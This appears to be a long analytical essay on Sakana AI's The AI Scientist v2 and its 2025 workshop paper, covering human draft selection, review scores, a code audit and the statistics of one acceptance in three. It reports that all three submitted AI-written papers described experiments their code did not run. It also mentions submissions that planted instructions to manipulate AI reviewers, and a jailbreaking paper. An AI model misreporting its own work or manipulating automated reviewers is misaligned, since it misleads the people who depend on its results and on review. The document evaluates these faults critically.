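The AI Scientist also uses language models to judge research ideas before a paper is written. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well language models judge proposals for AI safety research. Experienced researchers scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only the judgements that the researchers felt strongly about, which left 92 pairs of proposals with a clear favourite. They estimate that a human expert would pick the favourite 77% of the time. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 picked it 60% of the time. With 92 pairs, random guessing would usually score between 40% and 60%, so this result is barely distinguishable from chance.

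A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor Fable 5 had put in enough effort. By the commenter's estimate, the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, while Fable 5 wrote very little reasoning and could not search the web. The benchmark also measures agreement with experts' preferences, and nobody ran the proposed studies to see which worked.

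*SoundnessBench* (2026) tests whether language models can judge the soundness of 1,099 proposals reconstructed from ICLR submissions. Experts also judged some of the proposals without seeing the finished papers. Measured against those judgements, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B with a standard prompt recognised all the sound proposals but only 5% of the weak ones, so a pipeline that used it to screen ideas would have spent computing time on nearly every bad one. A more aggressive prompt raised its success on weak proposals to 56% but lowered it on sound ones to 74%, which took balanced accuracy from 53% to 65%. In Sakana AI's tests of o4-mini, by contrast, telling the model to reject when unsure made it stricter but hardly better at distinguishing good papers from bad ones.

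## The ICLR 2025 workshop experiment: selection, scores and errors

In February 2025 the developers sent three v2 manuscripts, chosen from a much larger pool, to the ICBINB workshop. They later checked each manuscript against its code.

### A workshop for negative results

The ICBINB workshop series aims to promote "slow science" and discuss surprising and negative results, according to its official ICLR page, *I Can't Believe It's Not Better*. The 2025 call for papers, *ICLR 2025 workshop I Can't Believe It's Not Better*, invited submissions on failed experiments and unexpected difficulties in applying deep learning to real-world problems. In its guidelines, the workshop asked reviewers to identify the negative outcome and judge how well the paper investigated it. Reviewers could also nominate papers for an "Entropic Award" for the most surprising negative result.

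Sakana AI says it picked this workshop for its broad scope, and argues that science needs negative results but rarely publishes them. The workshop also suited the system, because most new ideas in machine learning don't work. A main-conference paper that proposes a method normally has to show an improvement, but at ICBINB a paper about a method that fails can still be good if the experiment could have shown the method working.

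The developers agreed the plan beforehand with ICLR's leadership and the workshop's organisers, and the University of British Columbia's ethics board approved it. The developers would submit only three papers, to avoid overburdening the referees, and would withdraw them after review whatever the scores, to avoid setting a precedent for publishing fully automated research before the field had agreed on rules for it. Because the papers were withdrawn, they never appeared on OpenReview's public forum, so readers have to rely on the reviews the developers reprinted.

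ICBINB took submissions until 6 February. It told referees in its guidelines that 3 of the 43 submissions were AI-generated, without saying which, and let anyone who objected opt out by 11 February. (The guidelines show that referees had advance notice. Yamada and colleagues say so in one place, but write in another that referees learned of the experiment only after the review.) The notice may have lowered scores by making some referees harsher on a sloppy paper, while the opt-out may have raised them by removing the people most hostile to AI-written work. The developers do not report how many referees opted out.

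### How 161 ideas became three papers

The developers say no human edited the code, figures or text of the submitted papers. Humans chose which ideas to run and which manuscripts to submit. The supplement to *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* gives the numbers for both selections.

| Submitted paper | Ideas to choose from | Experiment runs | Write-ups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compositional regularization (accepted) | 25 | 8 | 24 |
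| Label noise (rejected) | The same 25 | 6 | 7 |
| Pest detection (rejected) | 136 | 16 | 6 |

In total, the three submissions came out of 161 ideas, 30 experiment runs and 37 write-ups.

The system produced the 25 ideas from the workshop's theme. The developers then changed the prompt to favour fields such as agriculture, finance and public health, which produced the other 136. The applied paper needed more human help, because v2 struggled to fetch real-world datasets by itself. The developers picked several datasets from Kaggle, a website that hosts them, and chose an idea that fitted one of these. It was a collection of photographs of crop pests and diseases. They downloaded it by hand and cut it to a tenth of its size to speed up the experiments, but the finished paper describes the full 25,126 images.

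The developers filtered the work by hand at every stage. They kept ideas that matched the call for papers and looked feasible for current models. They dropped experiments if the code had errors, the design did not reflect the hypothesis, or the early stages of the search gave no working result. Then they checked the drafts for broken citations, missing or duplicated figures, unclear legends and excess length.

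The filters missed two kinds of fault that the developers say they screened out. Referees found citations printed as "(?)" in both rejected papers, and the label-noise paper repeats several figures in its appendix. In their own reviews, the developers rate the presentation of both rejected papers as poor, although they write in the same document that all three papers showed "conceptual soundness, experimental rigor, and professional presentation".

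The April 2025 technical report gives a different account. Yamada and colleagues report about twenty ideas per batch, where the later count is 25 and 136. They describe one manuscript per run, which is inconsistent with 24 write-ups from 8 runs. They also say the team chose the best manuscript for each idea by its "overall coherence and scientific quality", whereas the main text of the 2026 paper lists only fit with the topic, correct code and correct formatting as criteria. I think this last discrepancy is the most important, because a program could check for broken citations, but picking the best science from a stack of drafts is a large part of what a supervisor contributes.

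The developers reply that the filtering did not change the papers. Without it, the system would have produced the same three along with many others, at a greater total cost. This is a good answer to the suspicion that humans wrote the accepted paper, but someone still has to find the good paper among the rest. Yamada and colleagues say the team could have avoided selection by sending everything to peer review. The 37 write-ups alone would have nearly doubled the workload of a workshop with 40 other submissions. Giving all 161 ideas the same treatment as the chosen three, with about 10 runs and 12 write-ups each, would have produced about 2,000 manuscripts.

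In Scientific American's *An AI-authored paper just passed peer review. The scientific community isn’t ready*, Jeff Clune, one of the developers, estimates that a paper costs around $140. If each run cost that much, the 30 runs behind the three submissions cost about $4,200, and running all 161 ideas at the same average of ten runs per idea would have cost about $225,000.

### The advantage of 24 drafts

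The accepted paper was chosen from 24 write-ups, and the two rejected papers were chosen from 7 and 6. If the quality of write-ups followed a bell curve, each write-up were an independent draw, and the team always picked the best, the best of 24 would average 1.95 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1.35 for the best of 7 and 1.27 for the best of 6. If a standard deviation were worth one point on the referees' ten-point scale, the number of drafts alone would give the accepted paper a lead of about 0.7 points over the pest-detection paper, which was chosen from 6.

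Real write-ups are not independent, because all the drafts for a paper share an idea. Drafts from the same run also share its results, so a bad experiment spoils every draft from that run. The supplement does not list how many of the 24 write-ups came from each of the 8 runs. If the team chose a run first, as the order of its filters suggests, all 24 may describe the same results.

This shrinks the advantage. If every pair of write-ups has a correlation of *ρ*, the expected lead of the best one over the mean is multiplied by √(1 − *ρ*). With *ρ* = 0.7, the best of 24 would be 1.07 standard deviations above the mean and the best of 6 would be 0.69. The team's judgement is also imperfect. If its ranking of the write-ups had a correlation of only 0.5 with their real quality, both figures would halve.

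The extra drafts probably still helped, mostly with presentation, since that is what varies between write-ups of the same experiment. Of the three papers, only the accepted one has no "(?)" where a citation should be.

### The scores

The table adds the scores that the developers' own team gave the papers, judged once by workshop standards and once by conference standards.

| Paper | Referees' scores | Average | Team's workshop score | Team's conference score |
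|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compositional regularization | 6, 7, 6 | 6.33 | 5 | 4 |
| Pest detection | 3, 7, 4 | 4.67 | 3 | 2 |
| Label noise | 3, 3 | 3.00 | 3 | 2 |

(The supplement prints only two reviews of the label-noise paper. Its summary table gives just the 6.33 and two rejections.)

On the workshop's scale, 6 is just above the acceptance threshold. The average of 6.33 put the accepted paper in the top 45% of submissions, or around 19th of 43. The team, which had also read the code, rated it lower, as a borderline accept for a workshop. Clune told Scientific American that the system's papers "are okay but not great".

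A paper's score can depend heavily on who reviews it. One referee gave the pest-detection paper a 7, as high as any score the accepted paper got, and asked for little more than additional references. Another gave it a 3, objecting that the paper claimed to study deployment on real farms but never tested a model there.

Nobody made a formal decision on the paper described as accepted. The organisers knew about the planned withdrawal and wrote no meta-review, and Sakana AI acknowledged in March 2025 that the organisers could in theory still have rejected the paper. According to the 2026 paper, the organisers said they would in all likelihood have accepted it. The 2026 paper's supplement lists the result as "Accepted" without qualification.

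### What the accepted paper tested

In the paper, *Compositional Regularization: Unexpected Obstacles in Enhancing Neural Network Generalization*, the system proposed adding a penalty during training to encourage a neural network to develop compositional generalization. This is the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts. For example, someone who can work out 3 + 4 and 7 × 2 can also work out 3 × 7.

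The original proposal was to use SCAN and COGS, two benchmarks designed to test compositional generalization, and then to try machine translation and other language tasks. The finished paper uses only short arithmetic expressions, although the workshop's organizers had asked for a real-world use case in their call for papers.

The network is a long short-term memory network, or LSTM. It reads a sequence one symbol at a time and updates an internal memory, called the hidden state, after each symbol. Here it reads an expression such as "3+4" and outputs a number, which counts as correct if it is within 0.5 of the true answer. According to the paper, training minimises

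*L*<sub>total</sub> = *L*<sub>main</sub> + *λL*<sub>comp</sub>, where *L*<sub>comp</sub> = [1/(*T* − 1)] Σ ‖*h*<sub>*t*+1</sub> − *h*<sub>*t*</sub>‖².

*L*<sub>main</sub> is the mean squared error of the answers, *h*<sub>*t*</sub> is the hidden state after symbol *t*, and *T* is the number of symbols. The second term is a penalty, with strength *λ*, that discourages the hidden state from changing much from one symbol to the next. The paper asserts that this favours a simple form of compositionality but does not explain why it should help with new combinations.

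The system trained the network on 1,000 random expressions and tested it on 200 others, which the paper describes as "not seen during training". Without the penalty, the network got about 84% right. Raising *λ* made the penalty term smaller, as intended, but accuracy did not improve and sometimes fell. The network did worse on more complex expressions, with or without the penalty. The paper concludes that forcing a network towards compositional structure may conflict with learning the task.

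### What the code showed

The developers' audit found that many test expressions also appeared in the training set. The code randomly picks two numbers from 1 to 9 and an operator, generates the training and test sets separately, and never removes duplicates. With *k* operators, only 81*k* different expressions are possible. When the developers generated the data ten times with addition and multiplication, an average of about 57% of the test set overlapped with the training set.

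The real overlap is almost certainly much larger than 57%. Two operators give 162 possible expressions, and the training set is 1,000 random draws from them. The chance that a given expression never appears in training is (1 − 1/162)<sup>1000</sup>, or about 0.2%, so more than 99% of the test questions should also appear in training. The 57% figure probably comes from counting each repeated expression only once. 200 draws from 162 expressions produce about 115 different expressions, and 115 out of 200 is 57.5%. Even with four operators, about 95% of the test questions would have appeared in training.

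The developers say the overlap "could affect the reliability of the results". I think the problem is more serious, because the experiment was meant to test generalization to new combinations but included almost none. It mostly measured how well the network had learned expressions it was trained on. Even if the penalty did help with new expressions, this experiment would have had little chance of showing it. The negative result may well be true, but the paper provides very little evidence for it.

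The paper's equation also applies the penalty to the LSTM's hidden state, whereas the code applies it to the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the symbols before the LSTM processes them. A symbol has the same embedding wherever it appears. In an expression like "3+4", every neighbouring pair consists of a digit and an operator, so the penalty pulls the embeddings of digits and operators towards each other. The penalty is smallest when all symbols have the same embedding, and then the network cannot tell a 3 from a plus sign. It is therefore unsurprising that a strong version of this penalty sometimes hurt accuracy, but that result is little evidence about how a penalty on the hidden state would perform.

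Greater "complexity" also means only that there are more operators to choose from, because every expression in the code that the developers publish has two numbers and one operator. The introduction mentions nested expressions, but the data had none.

The text misreads several of its own figures. The most serious case is in the appendix, which reports on adding attention, a mechanism that lets the network focus on the most relevant symbols. The text calls the result similar to the baseline, but the figure shows 100% accuracy with attention, far above the LSTM alone. The developers re-ran this experiment with the numbers 10 to 19 in place of 1 to 9. Accuracy fell from 100% to 56% with attention and from 85% to 0% without it, and they concluded that the original task had been too easy for the attention model. (Two operators and ten numbers allow only 200 expressions, so the harder test would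 have had the same overlap.)

The paper also has smaller errors. One caption describes falling validation accuracy, but the plot shows rising validation loss. The text gives a baseline accuracy of 84%, but the plot goes up to only 40%. The paper cites a 2016 textbook as the source of the LSTM, which Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced in 1997. Some listed settings are also wrong. For example, the dropout rate (the share of the network switched off at random during training) is listed as 0.2, but the code used 0.3.

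People had to read the code, regenerate the data and re-run experiments to find all this. Yamada's *The AI Scientist-v2*, the abstract of a talk at the same workshop, lists the time needed to verify AI outputs as one of the remaining challenges.

### What the referees could have caught

The table compares what the referees could have noticed with what the two published reviews mention.

| Fault | Visible in the paper? | In the published reviews? |
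|---|---|---|
| Test questions repeat training questions | Only by inference | No |
| Penalty acts on embeddings | No | No |
| No explanation of why the penalty should help | Yes | Yes, in one |
| LSTM credited to the wrong source | Yes | No |
| Caption names the wrong quantity | Yes | No |
| Baseline accuracy differs between text and plot | Yes | No |
| Attention result misread | Yes, in the appendix | No |
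| Listed settings differ from the code | No | No |

A careful referee might have suspected that the training and test sets overlapped, because the paper gives single-digit examples and a training set of 1,000, and there are not many different single-digit sums. But the paper does not give the range of numbers or explain how the system separated the two sets, and it explicitly says that the test expressions were new.

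The referee who gave a 7 reported a confidence of 4 out of 5. In the review, the referee described the penalty as acting on the hidden state, as anyone relying on the paper would, and mentioned expressions of varying length, which the printed code does not produce. The referee also noted that the paper tested only an LSTM and suggested trying transformers because their attention mechanism might help. The appendix already included an experiment with attention, and its figure showed perfect accuracy. The referee had probably skipped the appendix, as the guidelines allowed, or trusted its text over its figure.

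In the other published review, the reviewer gave the paper a 6 with a confidence of 2, which on the workshop's form means the reviewer quite likely did not understand central parts of the paper. The review is two paragraphs long, and its main reason for acceptance is that the paper fits the workshop's theme. The third reviewer did not respond when the developers asked for permission to publish. Yamada and colleagues write that all the reviewers wanted a clearer justification for the penalty, but this request appears in only one of the two published reviews.

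Reviewers often miss errors like these. In the study that planted a major error in a conference paper, most human referees did not mention the faulty part either.

The referees did better with the rejected papers, where faults in the experiments had left visible gaps in the text. The label-noise paper studies how wrong labels in training data affect calibration, which is how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. It claims to evaluate temperature scaling, a standard correction for overconfident models, but a referee complained that the effect was unclear. The audit found that the system had written the code for temperature scaling but never used it. The referees could not have known that the code ran only 20 or 30 rounds of training, when the paper reports 100.

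Another referee could not work out what the pest-detection paper meant by "multi-dataset training", since its datasets had different numbers of classes. The system had written code to train one model on all the datasets, but that code did not run successfully, so the system used a version that trained a separate model on each. The accepted paper's most serious faults were not visible in its text, which describes a coherent experiment that differs from the one the code ran.

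### The Automated Reviewer's verdicts

The developers also ran the Automated Reviewer on the three papers with its usual conference prompt. It rated all three below the acceptance bar, in line with the team's own conference scores. This is mild evidence that the papers were weaker than a typical ICLR reject. If the reviewer's errors are independent and occur at the 2026 version's rates, it would reject three typical rejects in a row only 11% to 17% of the time.

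The developers then recalibrated the prompt for a workshop, and the automated reviewer rated one paper above the acceptance threshold, the one the human referees had favoured. The developers do not publish the recalibrated prompt or the scores the automated reviewer gave.

This agreement would be more impressive if the developers had settled on the new prompt before they knew the outcome, but the sources do not show that they did. The supplement gives neither the date of the recalibration nor the version of the reviewer used. An earlier version could have judged the papers before the results came in, but the 2026 reviewer uses o4-mini, which OpenAI released on 16 April 2025, six weeks after the 5 March deadline for workshop decisions.

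The order matters because someone who already knows the outcome can adjust the threshold until only one paper passes. That will be the right paper whenever the reviewer ranks it first, which would happen one time in three if the reviewer ranked the three papers at random.

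## What one acceptance out of three submissions shows

People have used the workshop result to support four different claims:

- The AI Scientist can write a paper that passes peer review at a workshop.
- It does so at a useful rate.
- Its papers are as good as human ones.
- Its findings are true.

Yamada and colleagues write that they wanted to see whether v2 could produce "at least one paper that survives peer review", and they leave the success rate to future work. In the same report, they also make a claim about quality, calling the outcome encouraging evidence that v2's research is "on par with top-tier Machine Learning workshop papers". They do not claim that the findings are reliable. In the supplement to *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, the developers advise against taking the scientific content at face value and suggest treating the papers as hints for other researchers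 to follow up.

### From the technical report to the headlines

In the title of its March 2025 announcement, Sakana AI called the paper a "Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication", although the developers withdrew it before publication. In a footnote, the company defined "passing" peer review as getting an average score above the workshop's average acceptance threshold. It also reported the two rejections and workshops' high acceptance rates, so anyone who read the whole announcement got an accurate account.

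Sakana AI's March 2026 post about the Nature paper leaves out the rejections and the acceptance rate. It calls the experiment the "Turing Test" of science and reports that the accepted paper scored higher than 55% of the human-authored papers. That figure is right if the paper came 19th of 43, since 22 of the 40 human papers would then rank below it. The comparison with Turing's test is looser, because a judge in that test tries to tell a machine from a person, whereas the workshop's referees rated papers and could give a 6 to one they were certain a machine had written.

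Other accounts left out more of the context. UBC Computer Science's *Researchers create an “AI Scientist” that conducts its own scientific research* (2026) mentions only the submission that passed. UBC Science's *New AI scientist conducts its own research* (2026) describes the system as working "all without the assistance of humans", although people chose which ideas to run and which drafts to submit. R&D World left the word "workshop" out of its headline. Krammer (2026), in an article for The Conversation that the technology site Stuff republished, confused two papers and wrote that ICLR had accepted the one describing the pipeline. That paper is the developers' own account in *Nature*, and the workshop's referees never saw it.

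Some reporters were careful from the start. The Decoder, for example, gave the typical acceptance rates for workshops and main conferences side by side. *Nature*'s editors say in *AI scientists are changing research* (2026), an editorial reprinted by The Point, that peer review led the developers to tone down their statements about automating the whole research process, because humans had helped to filter the outputs.

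### One success in three

Suppose that each paper the team might submit has the same chance *p* of acceptance, independently of the others. The workshop then accepts exactly one of three with probability 3*p*(1 − *p*)², and at least one with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)³.

| Chance of acceptance for each paper | Exactly one of three accepted | At least one of three accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.24 | 0.27 |
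| 30% | 0.44 | 0.66 |
| 70% | 0.19 | 0.97 |

A typical submission to this workshop had a 70% chance of acceptance, and papers with a 10% chance would be very weak. One acceptance in three submissions is about 1.3 times as likely with such weak papers as with typical ones, which is hardly evidence either way. A 30% chance fits the result well, but makes it only 2.3 times as likely as a 70% chance does. The exact 95% confidence interval for the chance of acceptance is about 1% to 91%.

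The result does rule out a near-perfect success rate. If each paper had a 95% chance of acceptance, the workshop would accept at most one of the three less than 1% of the time. This supports the developers' statement that the system does not consistently reach workshop level. The result does not show that its papers are worse than the typical submission, because three typical submissions would get at most one acceptance 22% of the time.

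The independence assumption is doubtful. One system wrote all three papers, one team picked them, and the notice about AI-generated submissions may have made referees harsher or kinder to all of them. Correlated outcomes carry less information. In a beta-binomial model, a standard way to represent such correlation, a correlation of 0.2 between papers changes the probabilities of exactly one acceptance to 0.17, 0.32 and 0.18, which are even closer together.

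The accepted paper also barely passed, with an average score of 6.33 when the lowest passing score was 6. Judging by the eight scores the developers printed, referees' scores for the same paper have a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, so an average of three scores has a standard error of about 0.8. If 6.33 were the paper's true average, another three referees would give it an average below 6 about a third of the time. Eight scores give only a rough estimate of the spread, but the NeurIPS experiment showed that larger committees are inconsistent too.

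### A venue that accepts most papers

ICBINB accepted 70% of its 43 submissions, or about 30. If the decisions followed the scores, the paper in 19th place had 18 accepted papers above it and about 11 below it, so being in the "top 45%" of submissions put it in the lower half of the accepted papers. At the main conference's acceptance rate of 32%, only about 14 of the 43 would have been accepted, and this paper would have missed by five places. Competition at the main conference is probably also stronger, since Sakana AI notes that many conference papers begin as less polished workshop papers.

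The short format also limits what an acceptance shows. Four pages have room for one idea and a small experiment. A nine-page conference paper usually needs several datasets, comparisons with other methods and ablations, which give an automated system more chances to go wrong. Human authors at the workshop had the same page limit, so the format made the task easier for everyone and did not give the system an unfair advantage.

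The workshop had no rebuttal stage, so nobody has tested whether the system can defend or revise its work in response to criticism. The developers say that adding one would have meant undisclosed exchanges between an AI and human reviewers, which is a good reason to leave it out.

For reasons like these, some scientists discount the acceptance. *AI researchers are coming* (Sachs, 2026) quotes Jakob Macke, a professor of machine learning, as saying that not all scientists see a study accepted at this workshop as an actual peer-reviewed article.

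### The papers nobody submitted

The interval from 1% to 91% applies only to papers like the three submitted, which Sakana AI says the team "thought were the top 3", considering both quality and diversity. No referee saw the other 34 of the 37 write-ups, so the share of all 37 that would have passed could be anything from 1 in 37 (3%) to 35 in 37 (95%). If the team could recognise better papers, that share is probably lower than the share among papers it would choose to submit.

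Choosing the best of many drafts can make a weak system look much stronger. Suppose each draft has a 5% chance of being good enough for the workshop, and the team always finds a good one if it exists. The accepted paper was chosen from 24 drafts. If those drafts were independent, the chance that at least one was good enough would be 71%. If all drafts from the same experiment run succeed or fail together, there are only eight independent chances, one per run, and the figure falls to 34%, so about a third of the system's submissions could pass even though only 5% of its drafts would.

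Yamada and colleagues compare the selection to a professor deciding which students' work is ready to submit. This is a fair defence against the charge that the experiment favoured the machine, because the human researchers at the workshop had also judged their own papers ready to submit. But the selection means that the experiment tested the system together with an experienced supervisor, so the success rate of the system alone is still unknown.

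The developers state in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* that ICBINB was the only venue they submitted to, so there are no hidden failures elsewhere. Reporting the full count of attempts is also feasible for much larger projects. According to the survey *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026), the DeepScientist system generated about 5,000 ideas, carried out 1,100 validations and made 21 findings that counted as progress, which means about 2% of the validations led to progress.

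### Why the acceptance still matters

One success refutes a claim that something is impossible, however small the sample. Before 2025 there was good reason to doubt that a machine could write a passable paper from start to finish. Beel and colleagues, quoted by Sachs, compared the first version's work to that of "an unmotivated undergraduate student rushing to meet a deadline". The v2 paper then outscored more than half of the human papers at a real workshop. Some luck was probably involved, but luck also helps human authors, and the referees rejected the other two submissions, so they were not accepting everything.

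The fact that a system passed once in 2025 also remains true as models change. A precise success rate would be less lasting evidence. In the experiments Yamada and colleagues describe, v2's code came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, so v2's success rate would be a poor guide to that of a system built on current models.

The acceptance also provides independent evidence, because the three referees were outsiders who did not know which papers a machine had written. Any bias o4-mini has toward a certain style of writing cannot explain why they gave the paper a 6, a 7 and a 6. Their scores are better evidence of whether v2 can satisfy human referees than the hundreds of scores from the Automated Reviewer. They are no better as a check on the experiments, because the referees did not see the code either.

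Researchers disagree about how impressive this is. In Scientific American, Jodi Schneider of the University of Wisconsin–Madison said that a "mediocre graduate student" would also get one paper in three into a venue that accepts 70%. Even a student whose papers each had a 30% chance of acceptance would get at least one of three accepted 66% of the time. But Schneider added that a graduate student might need a semester to write a first accepted workshop paper, and v2 needs at most 15 hours. Maria Liakata of Queen Mary University of London called the approach "without any real novelty" and expects the future to lie in people working with AI agents, not in full autonomy.

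Clune agrees that the papers are mediocre but predicts that the system marks the start of "a new era of rapid scientific advances". Aaron Schein, one of the workshop's organisers, also expects the technology to keep improving. Yanan Sui, the senior workshop chair for ICLR 2026, worries more about the volume of AI-written papers and warns that they will probably "make things much worse" for peer review. Iryna Gurevych, whom Sachs quotes, thinks the greatest risk is that people will trust AI-generated results too much.

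None of these researchers thinks the accepted paper was excellent. They disagree mainly about what comes next, and three papers from a single month cannot show a trend. The developers' evidence for a trend is the rise in self-scores, so it has all the problems of that measure.

### A more informative experiment

To estimate the success rate to within ten percentage points with 95% confidence, the developers would need about

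*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / 0.10²

papers. That is 81 papers if the true rate is 30% or 70%, and 97 if it is 50%. Since nobody knows the rate in advance, they should plan for 97. Narrowing the margin to five points would take about 385.

The team should draw these papers at random from everything the system finishes, with only one paper per idea. A program could first discard papers with broken citations or missing figures, as long as the team writes the rules beforehand. The team could also submit a second group that it picks by hand. The difference between the two acceptance rates would show how much the human supervisor contributes.

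To find out whether the AI-written papers are as good as human ones, the same referees should also review human papers of similar length and topic, without knowing which are which. With about 93 papers in each group, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between acceptance rates of 70% and 50%.

Ninety-seven extra papers would more than triple the workload of a workshop with 40 human submissions, so they would have to be spread across 33 workshops at three per workshop. Using many venues would also show whether v2 can get papers accepted at workshops that don't focus on negative results. Each venue should make a formal decision, including any meta-review, before the developers withdraw the papers, so that there is no doubt about whether the organisers would have accepted them.

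The burden would fall mostly on the referees. Generating 97 papers would cost about $13,600 at Clune's estimate of $140 per paper. Reviewing each paper three times would take 291 reviews, less than 0.4% of the number ICLR needed in 2026. The developers could also pay referees to review the papers outside any venue. This would spare volunteers, but the referees might judge differently if publication didn't depend on their decisions.

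Someone independent should also audit the code of every paper without knowing its scores. The three existing papers, which were the ones the team liked best, all described something that the code did not do. The exact 95% confidence interval for three out of three is 29% to 100%, so this kind of fault is probably common in v2's papers. The auditors should check the human papers too, because otherwise nobody can say how much worse v2's papers are. The most useful result would be the share of papers that pass review and whose main finding also holds up in a corrected re-run.

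Before submitting anything, the developers should register how many papers they will submit, how they will sample them, what counts as "passing" and how they will analyze the results. They don't need to wait for a better system, because they could repeat the same protocol with each new version and see whether human referees also find that the papers are improving. Yamada and colleagues instead suggest measuring the success rate once the next generation of the system has improved.

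## Other AI-written papers at real venues, and the venues' rules

In spring 2025, two other companies announced that ICLR workshops had accepted papers by their AI systems, and one of the companies later placed a paper at a main conference. Since then, researchers have held a conference for AI-written work, and established venues have begun to reject papers because of how their authors used AI.

### Carl and Zochi

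Carl is an AI research system from the startup Autoscience Institute. By 3 March 2025, ICLR's Tiny Papers track, which is for very short papers, had accepted three of the four papers by Carl that Autoscience had submitted. AI News' *Autoscience Carl* (2025) describes the human involvement in the work as minimal. Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research* (2026) reports that the referees did not know an AI system had written the papers. ICBINB's referees, by contrast, had advance notice.

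In April, Autoscience announced that an ICLR workshop had also accepted a full-length paper by Carl. Buntz (2025) reports in *Startup Autoscience says its AI agent Carl just wrote the first academically peer-reviewed paper* that, according to the company, humans made only minor edits to its citations and formatting. Such edits add nothing to the science, but they can affect a review score. Sakana AI's team had left both of v2's rejected papers unedited, and referees noticed broken citations in each.

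Carl had three of four submissions accepted and v2 had one of three, but these samples are too small to rank the systems. The exact 95% confidence interval for Carl's success rate is 19% to 99%, which covers most of v2's interval. Carl also did about as well as ordinary submissions would. If a workshop accepts 65% of papers, four typical submissions would have a 56% chance of at least three acceptances.

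Autoscience called Carl the first AI system to produce peer-reviewed research, while *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* claims that The AI Scientist produced the first "fully AI-generated paper" to pass a standard peer review. Which claim is right depends on how much human help a paper can receive and still count as "fully AI-generated".

The startup Intology reached a more selective venue with its system, Zochi. In *Zochi publishes a paper*, a copy of its announcement on the forum LessWrong, the company reports that ACL 2025, the leading conference on language technology, accepted a paper by Zochi for its main proceedings. Joanne, a poster on the computer-science forum CSPaper, gives the title as *Tempest: Automatic Multi-Turn Jailbreaking of Large Language Models with Tree Search*. Jailbreaking means getting a chatbot to break its safety rules, here over several turns of conversation.

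ACL 2025 received more than 8,300 submissions and accepted 1,700 for the main conference, about 20%. It accepted another 1,392 for Findings, a companion publication. Intology contrasts the main conference's rate with the 60 to 70% that workshops like those at ICLR accept. Lenient reviewing is therefore a much less plausible explanation for an acceptance at ACL than for any of the workshop acceptances.

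How much an acceptance shows about Zochi also depends on the number of submissions. If each paper had a 5% chance of being accepted at ACL, ten independent submissions would produce at least one acceptance about 40% of the time.

### Sakana AI's next system

*The Agentic Scientist* (Lange, Grillotti et al., October 2026) describes Sakana AI's successor to The AI Scientist. The team used a development version to help write a paper on error diffusion, a way to train neural networks without backpropagation, the usual training algorithm. The team submitted only this paper, and ALIFE 2026, an artificial life conference, accepted it as a talk.

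Lange and colleagues present the paper as "co-scientist" work, in which people do research together with the system, and say it needed "limited human edits and verification". Its acceptance is evidence that people and the system can produce a publishable paper together, but weak evidence about what the system could do alone.

Several of the new system's checks target faults that the developers had found in v2's papers. When the system drafts a research task, one component verifies that the data for choosing among candidate programs doesn't overlap with the data for the final test. A similar overlap, between training and test questions, undermined v2's accepted workshop paper. In every round of revision, a separate agent compares the manuscript's numbers and conclusions with the recorded results. This check is needed because all three of v2's submissions described something that the code did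 not do.

But the auditing agent is a language model too, so it may miss the same errors as the agent that wrote the paper. Lange and colleagues still use the Automated Reviewer from the Nature paper for what they call "proxy evaluation scores".

### A conference for AI authors and AI reviewers

On 22 October 2025, researchers from Stanford University and Together AI held Agents4Science, an online conference where an AI system had to be the main author of every paper. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) describes the results. The organisers also released all submissions, including the rejected ones, with their reviews and scores on a page titled *Paper Submissions*.

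Authors submitted 315 papers (314 according to Science News' *A conference just tested AI agents’ ability to do science*). The organisers rejected 62 of them as incomplete. Three language models each reviewed the other 253, using NeurIPS's 2025 guidelines and a scale from 1 to 6. The 79 papers with an average of at least 4 went to a human expert, who did not see the AI reviews. The organisers then accepted 48 papers, or 19% of the complete submissions.

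| AI reviewer | Average score, all papers | Average gap from the human score, 79 papers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.30 | 0.91 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.0 | 1.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.23 | 2.73 |

The organisers gave all three models the same prompt, which they had refined by comparing AI scores with human scores on ICLR papers. Gemini's average score was still almost two points above GPT-5's, so calibrating a prompt on human-written papers evidently does not make different models score to the same standard.

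Gemini's gap of 2.73 also gives a rough upper limit on the experts' average score for these papers. The maximum score is 6, so if Gemini nearly always scored higher than the expert, the experts' average was at most about 3.3. On the NeurIPS scale, 3 is a borderline reject and 4 a borderline accept, so the typical paper that passed the AI reviewers' filter was probably below the acceptance threshold in the expert's view. No human expert scored the 174 papers that the filter removed, so nobody knows how many good ones it missed.

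In one review, Gemini called a paper on generating human-like text "groundbreaking" and "technically flawless", but the human expert suspected that the authors had either not finished the experiments or picked out the positive results. The AI reviewers also caught real errors. All three noticed that one paper's abstract did not match its contents, and one found a statistic that was 0.0148 in the text and 0.005 in a table.

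Invented references were a common problem. The organisers built a program that searched the web for every reference, and 142 of the 253 papers had at least one that it could not find. A failed search does not prove that a reference is fake, but some authors also reported that a high proportion of their AI's references were invented or only loosely related. Two submissions contained instructions meant to manipulate the AI reviewers, and the organisers accepted neither.

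Authors also had to estimate how much of the work AI had done. The reported percentages imply that in 59 papers AI did at least 95% of the work at every stage, and that the organisers accepted 7 of those (12%), compared with 21% of the rest. Bianchi and colleagues suggest that the better papers had more human involvement. That is plausible, but with so few papers the gap could easily be due to chance (p = 0.11). The result is also weak evidence about systems like The AI Scientist, because only one in six accepted papers used a specialised research agent. Most authors used general-purpose models.

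The 1st International Conference on AI Scientists (ICAIS 2025) used language models to run its review process. *MLReplicate* (2026) describes a test in which researchers submitted 37 papers to the conference, written by several autonomous systems, including both versions of The AI Scientist. Three automated reviewers assessed each paper, and 10 were accepted. No system averaged more than 2 out of 4 on the individual review criteria. The researchers gave different systems the same topics, but only one topic had papers accepted from two systems.

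An acceptance from automated reviewers is closer to a system's score of its own work than to a human referee's verdict, even when someone else built the reviewers. The researchers recognised this and sent the ten accepted papers to human experts, who gave each paper three more reviews.

### How many submissions AI writes

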